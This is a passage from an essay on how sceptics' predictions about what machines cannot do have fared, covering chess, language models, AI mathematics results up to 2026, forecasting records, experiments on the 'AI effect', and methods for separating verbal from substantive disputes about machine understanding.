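*Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, which Davis wrote after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, called Hofstadter's prediction "thoroughly disproved". Deep Blue could already beat almost anyone, yet all it could do was produce moves. It couldn't say what checkmate was, or whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov had won by stepping back from the game, finding the machine's weaknesses and exploiting them. The next version of Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Davis had allowed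 for that possibility, and maintained that a reasoner who can step back is far more adaptable than one who can't. That is plausible, but after 1997 it was no reason to expect a person to beat the best machines at chess.

Hofstadter responded, "Deep Blue plays very good chess—so what?" He was interested in what thinking is, and he didn't think a brute-force victory gave any insight into it. So he still believed that the machine wasn't thinking, and gave up the premise that beating everyone at chess requires general intelligence.

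Hofstadter responded differently to language models. In June 2022 he published an article in *The Economist* about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He and a friend had asked it absurd questions, such as the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it gave them a time. Hofstadter concluded that it had no idea what it was talking about. After the release of ChatGPT, he told Kim in *Doug Hofstadter* that the view that everything such systems produce is meaningless was "a misleading and misled opinion". He argued that words have meaning when they follow things in the world systematically and coherently over a long time. A sentence generator he wrote in the 1960s didn't meet that standard because it chose words at random. He thought the new systems largely did, so "I have to start assigning meaning to the symbols that they're using".

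In the same interview he acknowledged their errors, including a "proof" by ChatGPT that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, although *n* = 1 gives 4. But such nonsense was becoming rarer, and he now thought that some meaning implied some ideas, some thinking and some degree of consciousness.

Hofstadter gave up the premise that chess requires general intelligence, but with language models he gave up his denial that they understand. He treated the cases differently because people knew how Deep Blue chose its moves, and its method didn't involve general intelligence. The behaviour he observed in ChatGPT, however, was what gives words their meaning on his theory. Someone with a different theory of meaning, such as Searle, could accept the same observations and still deny that the system understands.

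### Predictions about learning from text

When Bender and Koller published their octopus argument in 2020, they reported that GPT-2 couldn't complete "Three plus five equals" and said they would argue that no pure language model could. They exempted systems with other kinds of training, but GPT-3, which appeared the same year, had learned only by predicting text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-3 some worked examples and then tested it on sums. It got every two-digit addition right but only about one in ten with five digits, so it evidently hadn't learned a method of addition that works for numbers of any length. GPT-3 would have confirmed a prediction of that failure, but it showed within a few months at most that the prediction about three plus five was wrong.

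LeCun gave a physical example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object will move with it. LeCun believed that no text in the world explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it without experience of the physical world. The task was specific enough to check. Transcripts of the interview soon contained the answer, so a later model that got his exact question right would prove little, but within about a year chatbots trained on text could answer variants of it too. People often write about examples of the rule, such as luggage on trains and cups on trays, even if they rarely state the rule itself.

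This refutes the claim that a model can't get the information from text. It doesn't show that a model trained on text could control a robot's hand, which was closer to LeCun's real concern.

### Mathematics up to December 2026

FrontierMath is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, run by the research group Epoch AI, whose answers a computer can check. When its hardest tier, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the 48 problems. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, puts the score at 97.6% and reports that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning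 that it was no longer hard enough to measure progress.

Hardly anyone expected this. At one point, traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* gave a 4% chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026.

Leaked answers don't appear to explain the scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. If leaked answers had raised the scores, OpenAI's models should have done better on the 28. GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 25% of those and 55% of the ones held back, though with so few problems the difference may be chance. A model that solves 98% of the 48 problems must also have solved nearly all the ones its developer couldn't see.

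Every problem in Tier 4 has an answer that its author already knows. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) recalls thinking there might be a large gap between solving such problems and having new insights. Partly for this reason, Todd had put the chance that AI would solve a major open problem by December 2027 at 7%. Todd was relying on a mild necessity premise, that a solution without new insight was unlikely but not impossible.

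In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The official problem allows a smooth outside force to act on the fluid. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the flow can blow up under such a force.

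As with the Riemann hypothesis, a computer checked every step of the proof. People still have to read the statement of the theorem, because the program can't check whether it matches the question mathematicians were asking. If the definition of "smooth" had allowed a force with a sudden jump, the program would have certified a correct proof of a less interesting theorem.

The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, which OpenAI denies having seen. If he is right, the system succeeded with the help of a human idea. That would matter to a claim that AI can originate such methods, but not to the claim that it can turn one into a complete proof. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof of blow-up with no outside force, also produced with a great deal of help from AI (Terence Tao, *Unforced Euler singularity,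 unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*, 2026).

Dreyfus thought digital computers couldn't prove hard theorems because finding a proof takes intuition as well as calculation. Computers have now proved such theorems, so either they have something that serves the same purpose as intuition, or intuition wasn't necessary. Gelernter's forecast about number theory also came true, more than 60 years late.

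### Todd's scoring of recent forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with what had happened. Superforecasters, who have an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd found that when company heads promised something in six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked well.

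| What was forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, for competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
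| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem such as a Millennium problem | Median of over 1,000 researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

"Almost everyone" is a little strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a different survey, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The result was 40.7%. The median was also fairly close on tests of programming and computer use. It was much too low only on a cybersecurity test, where it missed by 20 percentage points.

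Most of these forecasters didn't say that machines lacked anything, so their errors aren't evidence against a necessity premise. Todd's simpler explanation is that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration would last, and many forecasts fell between the earlier trend and the faster one. Todd also misread the test scores. On the kind of curve that describes progress on these tests, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. The forecasting record still shows that people who trusted their sense of what was far off have lately tended to underestimate the pace of progress, and a sceptic's confidence that some task is out of reach often comes from the same sense.

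Marcus was also plainly wrong to call a forecast that Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, made in July 2025 "pure fantasy". Todd cites Schmidt's forecast as one of the few that anticipated the mathematical results. But the phrase gives no reason for rejecting the forecast, so Marcus's error doesn't test any view about what machines lack.

### What sceptics got right

Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton now admits he was wrong about such jobs, where AI has made people more productive without replacing them. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, so the forecast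 about the job could fail even if the claim about scans was right.

Driverless cars arrived much later than their makers promised. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, and in 2020 it had none. Some doubters did name a missing property, common sense. They argued that cars need it because traffic keeps producing situations nobody has prepared for. They were right about the delay, and it seems fair to credit their reason for it. But companies now run driverless taxis in several cities, so driving there doesn't require human common sense.

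Critics of language models also predicted that systems trained to produce plausible text would keep confidently stating falsehoods. Hofstadter's example of the odd numbers is one case. Another is the 2025 finding by Loru and colleagues that models gave firm verdicts on news sources where people hesitated. This is probably the sceptics' most useful correct prediction, because it helped users know what to check and the fault persisted through several generations of models. The fault may still be reducible, and Hofstadter saw it becoming less common.

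### Reading the record fairly

Writers repeat sceptics' famous errors because they are entertaining, but rarely mention the sceptics who correctly said that something wouldn't happen. Suppose, for illustration, that sceptics make 100 predictions and half of them fail. If a collection includes all 50 failures but only 5 of the 50 successes, it will show a failure rate of 91% when the true rate is 50%.

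The remedy is to write down all the forecasts beforehand and grade every one. The State of AI Report, an annual review, does this. By its own count, 33 of the 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. Nobody has kept a comparable list of predictions that machines cannot do something because they lack a property such as understanding, so no one knows what share of those predictions has proved wrong.

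Predictions that a computer will "never" do something are harder to score, because a single success refutes them but no number of years without one can confirm them. A list of such predictions can therefore only get worse with time. Adding a date creates the opposite problem. Someone who said every year from 1958 to 1997 that no computer would beat the world chess champion in a match that year would have been right 39 times out of 40, but would have given no warning of the computer's win in 1997. A reader of Armstrong and colleagues' case study makes a similar point about Dreyfus, comparing him to a program that always gives the most common answer.

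A failed forecast may also have nothing to do with denial. After Kasparov's victory in 1996, the AI researcher Drew McDermott told students that computers would not be able to challenge the best players for many years. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admits that he was wrong. He had misjudged the speed of progress. The sceptical pattern described in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018) may be a similar misjudgement. Chauvet found that early successes, philosophical criticism and unexpected difficulties had recurred about every 30 years since 1958. The criticism returned on schedule in 2018, but the eight years since then have brought no stagnation.

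At the end of 2024, Marcus and Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made a bet that avoids several of these faults. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and writing books of Pulitzer Prize standard. The list and date are fixed, so a single spectacular success or blunder won't decide the outcome. But the bet tests a forecast about ability, so if Marcus loses, he can still maintain that the systems don't understand what they write.

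Predictions failed most clearly in chess, arithmetic and mathematics, where the rules are definite and a computer can check the result. Sceptics did better on driving and whole jobs. That pattern supports Frank, whose forecast is about sciences in which experiments are slow and nobody can verify a theory line by line. But the pattern isn't reliable. Dreyfus considered translating natural language totally intractable for digital computers, and harder than chess, because the meaning of a sentence depends on a context that no one can spell out in full. Language models now translate well without anyone having spelled out that context.

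## Do people change the standard once machines meet it?

Language models now translate well, so someone who agreed with Dreyfus that translation requires a grasp of context can conclude either that the models grasp context or that translation never required it. The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence, or as central to being human, once machines have it. People subject to it will keep drawing the second kind of conclusion, whatever the task. If many people do this, some denials that machines understand may be reactions to the machines' success rather than findings about the machines.

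The computer scientist Larry Tesler writes on his web page *CV* that around 1970 he said, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet", and that others later called this the AI effect. Hofstadter quoted him in 1979 as saying that *AI* is whatever hasn't been done yet, and that version became famous.

The two versions make different claims. Hofstadter's is about the name of a research field, which can change without anyone thinking less of the machines. O'Toole (2024), in *Quote*, a history of such sayings, gives the example of programs that factorise polynomials and do calculus, which were classed as AI at first and as a branch of algorithm design once they worked. Tesler's is about people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, and so have to find another name for whatever a machine or an animal can do. The historian Pamela McCorduck described the same reaction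 in 1979, writing that each new feat by a computer brought "a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". Sayings like these show that AI researchers felt unfairly treated, but not how common the reaction was.

### What experiments have found

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin tested part of the idea in five studies with 5,111 participants, reported in *The AI Effect* (2023). According to Simmons's *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (2023), they became interested when AlphaGo was beating the best Go players. People discussing the news seemed defensive and kept turning to what AI couldn't yet do.

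Santoro and Monin first listed 20 human attributes. They expected people to see ten as shared with AI, including using logic, using language, remembering things and recognising faces. They expected people to see the other ten as distinctively human, including having beliefs, a sense of humour, a personality and relationships. They then asked 200 people how capable humans and AI were of each. The respondents rated humans higher on all 20, but the gap was small for the shared attributes and large for the distinctive ones.

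In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable features of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. The other studies examined rival explanations, such as that participants were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, and found that merely mentioning advances in AI produced the effect. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin add that participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models widely known.

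Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would rate the shared attributes as *less* essential after reading about AI, but the ratings didn't fall. Readers who learned that machines were getting better at logic still thought logic was just as central to being human, even though they placed more weight on the attributes machines lack. This counts against Tesler's remark, at least as a description of these participants.

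Some of the change may have come from people comparing humans with something different, rather than from defensiveness. If you have just read about trees, using language is a good answer to what is special about human beings, but if you have just read about chatbots, having relationships is a better one.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Our tools redefine what it means to be us*, did find a downgrading, in three experiments with 920 Chinese participants. In the first experiment, one group read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency (the capacity to think and act), a second read that robots' agency was still low, and a third read nothing. Participants then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average rating was 4.65 in the first group, 5.20 in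 the second and 5.01 in the third.

Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's *d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. Here *d* was 0.59 between the high-agency and low-agency groups, and 0.46 between the high-agency group and the people who read nothing. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.59 means the average person in the low-agency group gave a higher rating than about 72% of the high-agency group.

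That is a moderate effect, but the scale makes it hard to interpret. Someone who has just learned that robots plan well may move planning towards the robot end because it now seems essential to robots, without thinking it matters any less to people. Xu and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no downgrading because they asked about abilities people had long thought machines shared, such as computation and detecting sounds. That explanation is less convincing for logic and language, which were also on Santoro and Monin's list.

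In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues tested whether people were defending human distinctiveness. They asked participants how far they agreed, for example, that robots blur the boundary between humans and machines. The sense of threat measured by these answers accounted for only about a fifth of the drop in the ratings.

In the third experiment, the researchers tried to change the sense of threat directly. All the participants read about advances in robots' agency. One group then read that the robots' behaviour was enough to establish humanlike agency, and the other that it wasn't, because fundamentally different mechanisms produced it. The second text denies agency in the same way that people deny that AI understands. Those who read it rated agency slightly higher as a human trait (4.84 against 4.63). The difference is small, but it suggests that people can keep humans special either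 by denying that a machine has an ability or by deciding that the ability never mattered much, and that those who do the first have less need to do the second.

Other people react by thinking less of human beings. *AI-induced dehumanization* reports that people who saw a humanlike mind in a machine with social and emotional skills went on to judge real people as less human and treat them worse. The effect was weaker when the machine had abilities no human could have.

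None of these experiments asked anyone to assess an argument about what a machine can do. Santoro and Monin asked what is essential to being human, and a person could become surer that love is essential while accepting every claim about what AI can do. Even if a study proved that most sceptics feel threatened, their arguments could still be sound. Suppose a translator who is afraid of losing her job says that a system mistranslates legal idioms, and gives ten examples. Her fear is a reason to check the examples, but it has no bearing on whether the translations are wrong. Her motive matters more if she says only that the translations "lack something", because then we have little to go on except her judgement. The same is true of a company that sells the system and says only that customers find it brilliant.

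### The same dispute about animals

People used to point to language, reason and logic to distinguish themselves from animals, as Monin told Simmons. These are now among the traits people share with machines. Researchers who study animal minds have argued about shifting standards for decades, and Gilestro, whose laboratory studies insects, thinks the arguments about AI follow the same pattern.

In 1999 the primatologist Frans de Waal coined the word *anthropodenial* for rejecting in advance any suggestion that animals have humanlike mental features. He argued that if two related species act alike in similar circumstances, the simplest explanation is that they have similar motives. Buckner's *anthropofabulation*, the habit of judging other creatures against an inflated picture of human ability, makes the problem worse, because an observer who exaggerates human reasoning and dismisses animal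 reasoning will see a much larger gap between them than there is.

Gilestro gives the example of bumblebees, whose brains contain about a million nerve cells. In a 2017 experiment, bees learned to roll a ball to a target for a sugary reward by watching a demonstrator. When they were tested alone, they used the nearest ball instead of the more distant one the demonstrator had moved. According to Gilestro, sceptics responded to this and similar findings by insisting that insects only follow simple rules.

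He also describes decades of argument about New Caledonian crows, which make hooked tools and can use one tool to fetch another. Sceptics first attributed this behaviour to instinct, then to conditioning, then to a specialised adaptation. Gilestro regards the changing explanations as evasion, but they could equally be good science. Instinct reasonably explains why a crow makes the hooks its species always makes, but it is a poor explanation for bending unfamiliar wire. Each failed explanation gave researchers a reason to run a more demanding experiment, and biologists now widely accept that crows reason about causes.

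Sceptics are sometimes right to change a test after it has been passed. In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. After Hans passed the original test, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst changed it so that the questioner didn't know the answer, and Hans failed. The horse had been responding to tiny movements that people made when he reached the right number.

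De Waal's argument is also somewhat weaker for machines. He was comparing related species, which probably inherited similar brains and motives from a common ancestor. A language model and a person have no such ancestor, so similar behaviour is weaker evidence of a similar cause, as Maudlin argued. Gilestro asks only that machines' behaviour count as evidence, not proof, which seems fair.

### Gilestro's mimicry trap

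Gilestro uses the term *mimicry trap* for a combination of three things:

1. Someone is committed in advance to the view that a certain kind of entity can't have some mental capacity, often because of what it is made of.
2. The entity behaves in a way that would be evidence of the capacity in anything else.
3. The person reclassifies this behaviour as imitation, simulation or the like, so that the original view survives.

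Each of these changes to the standard can be reasonable. Pfungst, for example, reclassified a horse's apparent arithmetic as a response to its questioners' cues. Changing the standard stops being reasonable when no possible evidence could change the person's view. Gilestro offers seven tests for recognising this, most of which he collected from earlier writers.

| Test | Question for the sceptic | Warning sign |
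|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | What evidence would change your mind? | No result could ever show intelligence |
| Invisible absence | Is the missing quality one that nobody could observe? | The outputs match an intelligent being's, but the "essence" is supposedly missing |
| Ontological precedence | Does the conclusion follow just from what kind of thing this is? | The argument gives the same verdict whatever the evidence |
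| Consistency | Would you apply this standard to people? | Machines face a different standard from living things |
| Goalposts | Did the criteria change after the machine met them? | A benchmark loses its importance once a machine passes it |
| Mechanism | Are you objecting to how it works rather than to what it does? | The process is used to dismiss the performance |
| Contamination | Do you treat learning as a disqualification? | Training data counts against a machine, but education doesn't count against a person |

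Gilestro thinks failing any one of the first three tests is enough to identify the trap. His challenge to sceptics to say in advance what would change their minds combines these three tests into one question. Failing one of the other four proves little, because an objection of that sort may be right in a particular case. For instance, the taxi network's impossible streets were a flaw in its mechanism and a good reason to expect trouble on detours. He suspects a trap only when someone makes such objections wholesale, without checking whether they apply.

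Essentialist arguments fail the third test by definition. They can't be objections to a capability claim, because they lead to the same conclusion about a machine that could do the task and one that couldn't. They could still be true. Nerve cells may be necessary for understanding, for example, but since no performance could bear on the matter, anyone who holds that view would need to defend it in some other way.

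The tests are also easy to apply too harshly. Gilestro says that the 2025 paper by Loru and colleagues on judging news sources fails six of the seven, at least in part. The models agreed with expert ratings 85–97% of the time and the human participants did no better than chance, yet the paper described the models as producing an illusion of knowledge. He is right that this is an odd way to describe the better performer, but the paper's reason was that the models rely on word associations and statistical expectations instead of reasoning about context. That part of the complaint is falsifiable, because researchers could reword a news site's text without changing its content and see whether the models' verdicts change.

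Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who was writing accomplished poetry by her early teens. In 1772 the city's printers refused to publish her because they didn't believe an African woman could have written the poems. Following the scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr., he describes how eighteen prominent Bostonians, including the governor, questioned her about the classics and then signed a statement that she was the author. The statement appeared as a preface to her book in 1773.

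The statement answered the question of who wrote the poems, but Thomas Jefferson still denied that Phillis Wheatley was a poet. In *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785), he wrote that religion had "produced a Phillis Wheatley" but "could not produce a poet", and that the poems were "below the dignity of criticism". The last phrase sounds like a judgement of their quality, but it includes no specific fault that a reader could look for. Other people used her education against her, saying she had merely absorbed what she read. Gilestro sees the same reasoning in the claim that whatever a language model does must have come from its training data.

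He limits the comparison strictly to the form of a mistake in reasoning. He says that the wrongs done to enslaved Africans are in no way comparable to anything at issue with AI, and that his case against today's sceptics doesn't depend on the comparison. The comparison is also limited because Wheatley was a human being, so her poems were as good evidence of a poet's mind as anyone else's, and only prejudice made them seem weaker. People disagree about whether a machine's output is equally good evidence. Jefferson's example shows that this way of reasoning can protect a falsehood indefinitely, but not that everyone who reasons this way is wrong.

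### Why chess stopped being a test of intelligence

A test of intelligence is usually a stand-in for something else. In 1979, people cared less about having a machine that played chess than about whether a machine could think, and chess seemed a good way to find out. People who play it brilliantly have to plan, learn from their mistakes and imagine what an opponent intends. But Deep Blue won by calculating sequences of moves. This was a discovery about chess as well as computers, because the people who proposed the test hadn't thought it possible to win that way.

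Suppose someone in the 1970s believed that a machine with general intelligence would have a 90% chance of beating the world chess champion, and that a machine without it would have only a 1% chance (both figures are invented). A win would then multiply their odds that the machine was generally intelligent by 90. Later they learn how Deep Blue works, and realise that a sufficiently fast machine with no general intelligence would also win 90% of the time. A win now doesn't change the odds. They have lowered the value of the test after a machine passed it, and they were right to, because they learned that a machine without general intelligence was just as likely to pass.

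This defence justifies less than people sometimes think. It gives no reason to deny that Deep Blue played superb chess. Using it also means admitting a mistake. Anyone who was sure that championship chess required general intelligence has learned that their sense of what a task requires is unreliable, and should have been less confident when they said the same about the next task.

A good revision also replaces the old test with a better one. The questions that Davis said Deep Blue couldn't answer, such as what checkmate is, were sensible candidates for a new test, because a person who understands chess can answer them and a program that only searches for moves can't. Chatbots now answer them easily. Anyone who adopted these questions as the new standard should count that in the chatbots' favour, or explain how chatbots can answer them without understanding the game.

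People who complain about moving goalposts often treat the views of different people as if one person had changed their mind. Gilestro reports that in a 2024 study people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, no different from chance, and that many people then redescribed the Turing test as a test of deception or fluency. But he acknowledges that many philosophers had rejected the test long before. Searle, for example, can't have been reacting to a machine's success when he published the Chinese Room in 1980, because no machine could then come close to passing. Showing that someone moved the goalposts requires evidence that the same person accepted a test before machines passed it and rejected it afterwards. Floridi comes closest among Gilestro's examples, since he cited failure at the Turing test in 2023 and later relied on other reasons.

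### Telling a revision from an evasion

Someone who revises a standard honestly should be able to explain how the machine passed without the ability and give evidence for that explanation, not just assert that it must have used some trick. For example, the skin-lesion classifier relied partly on rulers in the photographs, so a test on photographs without rulers is clearly fairer.

The complaint that a model has seen the answers before can be a fair objection or a way of changing the standard. Researchers can test it by looking for leaked answers, writing new problems, or using unsolved ones. Gilestro cites a team that ran an AI system on 700 open conjectures from the Erdős collection and searched its written reasoning for signs that it had borrowed a solution without saying so. The team reported five apparently new solutions. If a critic still insists that the answers must have been in the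 training data, no check could satisfy them.

A model's size also limits how much it can have memorised. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 140 gigabytes, whereas Gilestro estimates its training text at 4 to 15 terabytes, roughly 30 to 100 times as much, so the model can't be a look-up table for everything it has read. It can still have memorised particular exam questions, which makes the complaint about memorisation reasonable for a famous test but much less so for a new one.

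A real shortcut should also cause failures elsewhere, so an honest critic can predict where. Pfungst could predict that Hans would fail if nobody present knew the answer. A critic who says that a model passed the bar exam by recalling similar questions should expect it to do badly on questions about a statute enacted last month, and should agree before the test on what counts as a low score. If the model does well, the critic has to give up that explanation instead of looking for another exam.

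Finally, the new standard should also make sense when applied to people, unless the job gives a reason to judge them differently. A critic might say that a proof shows no understanding if its author has read many similar proofs, but by that standard hardly any mathematician understands mathematics. Gilestro suggests imagining that the same language model had arrived on an alien probe, with the same behaviour and internal workings but no record of how it was built. He thinks many people would then give it more credit. He allows that how a system was built is evidence about what it can do, but that evidence should count for less as direct tests accumulate.

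Someone who used to say that proving a major conjecture would take real understanding might now dismiss a machine's proof of one as the product of an enormous search. They may be right. They could support the claim by examining how the machine found the proof, showing that search explains it, and naming a mathematical task that this kind of search won't manage. But if their only reason for dismissing the proof is that a machine helped to find it, they have changed the standard because a machine met it.

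## How else can a disagreement about capability be put?

Nobody can tell whether a standard has shifted unless both sides said at the start what they disagreed about. Before they design a test, they should check whether they disagree about the machine or are only using a word differently.

### Banning the word

A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, so that they always face each other with the trunk between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? William James answered that he does if "going round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and behind it. Everybody agrees about where the man and the squirrel were. This is what Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), calls a verbal dispute, one that arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means.

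His method for detecting such disputes is to ban the word and its near-synonyms, then ask the two sides to state their disagreement without them. If they find a sentence that they still dispute, and settling it would at least partly settle the original argument, they had a real disagreement and now have a clearer version of it. If they can't find one, they probably disagreed only about the word.

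Suppose a teacher says that a tutoring program doesn't understand fractions, and its developer says that it does. They agree not to use the words "understand", "know" and "grasp". The teacher might then say that the program will mark a right answer wrong when a pupil reaches it by an unusual route. If the developer denies this, they can test it by having the program mark 20 such solutions. But the teacher might instead accept that the program will mark every solution correctly, and object only that it has never divided a real object, such as a cake. The developer accepts that too. They then agree about what the program does and about its history, and disagree only about whether to call this "understanding fractions".

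A variant that Chalmers calls the subscript gambit replaces the disputed word with several numbered ones. It would suit a case that Chen and colleagues describe, in which four scientists argue about whether an AI system understands anxiety. One has found features of anxiety represented inside the system, another cites its test scores, a third cites its training history, and the fourth asks whether it has ever felt anxious. If they use four words, understanding₁ to understanding₄, they may discover that they accept one another's findings. They may still disagree about whether a clinic should let the system prescribe drugs, but evidence about wrong prescriptions can help settle that. For much the same reason, Nguyen would like separate words for the different facets of intelligence.

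Chalmers points out that a dispute about a word can still matter when a law or a contract contains the word. If a hospital requires someone who understands an operation to explain it to the patient, its lawyers have to decide whether a chatbot qualifies. They would need to consider the purpose of the rule, which they can't learn by testing the chatbot.

### Submarines and Turing's forecast

In 1984 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and Russian speakers use the same verb for fish and ships. We can't learn anything about a vehicle's speed or engine from these choices of verb.

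The comparison fits a dispute in which both sides agree about what the machine will do and how it works. It fits less well when one side suspects a hidden flaw, like the impossible streets in the taxi network's map. Someone who asks "Does it really know the city?" may be asking, clumsily, whether the network can handle detours, and anyone who dismisses the question as a quibble will miss a useful warning.

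In 1950 Turing predicted that the use of the word "thinking" would change, so that by the end of the century people would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". According to Rapaport, the meanings of words often widen in this way. When Turing wrote about computers in 1936 he meant people who calculated, but by 1950 he had to distinguish human computers from digital ones. Rapaport thinks the use of words has altered as Turing predicted, although educated opinion hasn't yet accepted that machines have passed his test.

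That seems half right. People waiting for a chatbot's answer say that it is thinking, and nobody objects, but anyone who says so in an argument about AI should still expect to be contradicted. In any case, a change in how people use a word isn't evidence about machines, just as Pluto itself didn't change when astronomers stopped calling it a planet in 2006.

### Qualified words

Chalmers recommends asking what we want beliefs to explain and which states can explain it, rather than what a belief really is. In 2025 he proposed the term *quasi-belief* for language models. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if we can make sense of its behaviour by treating it as having that belief, whether or not it really believes anything. This is less demanding than F-belief because it doesn't require any particular internal state. If an assistant program rearranges your week around a Thursday meeting, a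 sceptic and a defender can both say that it quasi-believes the meeting is on Thursday. They can then discuss something more useful, such as whether it will still have the right day next week.

The prefix "quasi" has its own problems. It sounds like "not really", so a defender may feel that it concedes the argument, while a sceptic may worry that people will soon drop it. The standard for quasi-belief is also so low that a chess program may quasi-believe its queen is in danger. The word is therefore useful for describing behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect anything more of the system.

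Murray Shanahan has argued for caution with ordinary words such as "knows". He says that if you ask a bare language model who first walked on the Moon, you are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the text people have written. "Neil Armstrong" is a good answer to both questions. But people who say the model "knows" this may expect it to do other things that knowledgeable people do, such as checking a doubtful fact. As Rapaport notes, Shanahan distinguishes the bare model from products that can search the web, which can check such a fact.

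Shanahan's caution about the word "knows" is sensible, but a replacement should be at least as informative. "It produces likely continuations" is less informative, because it is true of accurate and inaccurate models alike. "It answers 98 out of 100 questions like this correctly without a search tool" also avoids "knows", and is much more informative to a user.

Some words may be impossible to replace without loss. Chalmers calls a concept *bedrock* if people can have a real disagreement about it that nobody can restate in more basic terms, and he thinks consciousness is one. Two people might agree about everything a mouse does and everything in its brain, and still disagree about whether it is conscious. If they ban "conscious", "experience" and "feel", they can no longer say what they disagree about, but Chalmers thinks the disagreement is still real. Daniel Dennett would have replied that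 once they know how the mouse functions, there is nothing left to disagree about.

If the teacher meant that the tutoring program has no conscious insight into fractions, banning the word may have hidden a real disagreement. But that disagreement isn't about capability, since she has already accepted that the program will mark every solution correctly.

Replacing "understands" with a list of completed tasks does lose something relevant to capability. "She understands fractions" helps us predict how a pupil will handle questions nobody has thought of yet, while a list of the tasks a program has done covers only those tasks. A good replacement has to describe a whole class of tasks and how the testers chose their questions from it.

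### Marking the disputed part

Rosenbloom (2026), in *From Scientific Controversies to Structured Understandings*, would keep a disputed word and mark which parts of its meaning people disagree about. His *essential analysis* divides a concept into an "essence", what everyone agrees is necessary, and a "definitional space", which maps the features they don't agree on.

One of Rosenbloom's examples is an old argument about whether a mind needs symbols. In his account, the two sides agree that a symbol is an atom or placeholder. Their disputes include whether symbols must combine into expressions, stand for other things, trigger procedures or have numbers attached to them. Traditional AI programs and neural networks then differ in which of these features they have, and researchers can ask which ones a particular job requires.

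Intelligence is harder to analyse because existing definitions cover different things. Some concern acting rationally in the present, which Rosenbloom calls immediate intelligence. Others add improvement over a lifetime, and the most demanding also add many other things, including language, self-awareness, feelings and education. He tentatively proposes adaptivity as what they all have in common. These distinctions could help two people arguing about a language model whose internal numbers stay fixed after training. They can both be right if one is impressed by how well it handles the current problem and the other complains that it will handle the same problem no better next year.

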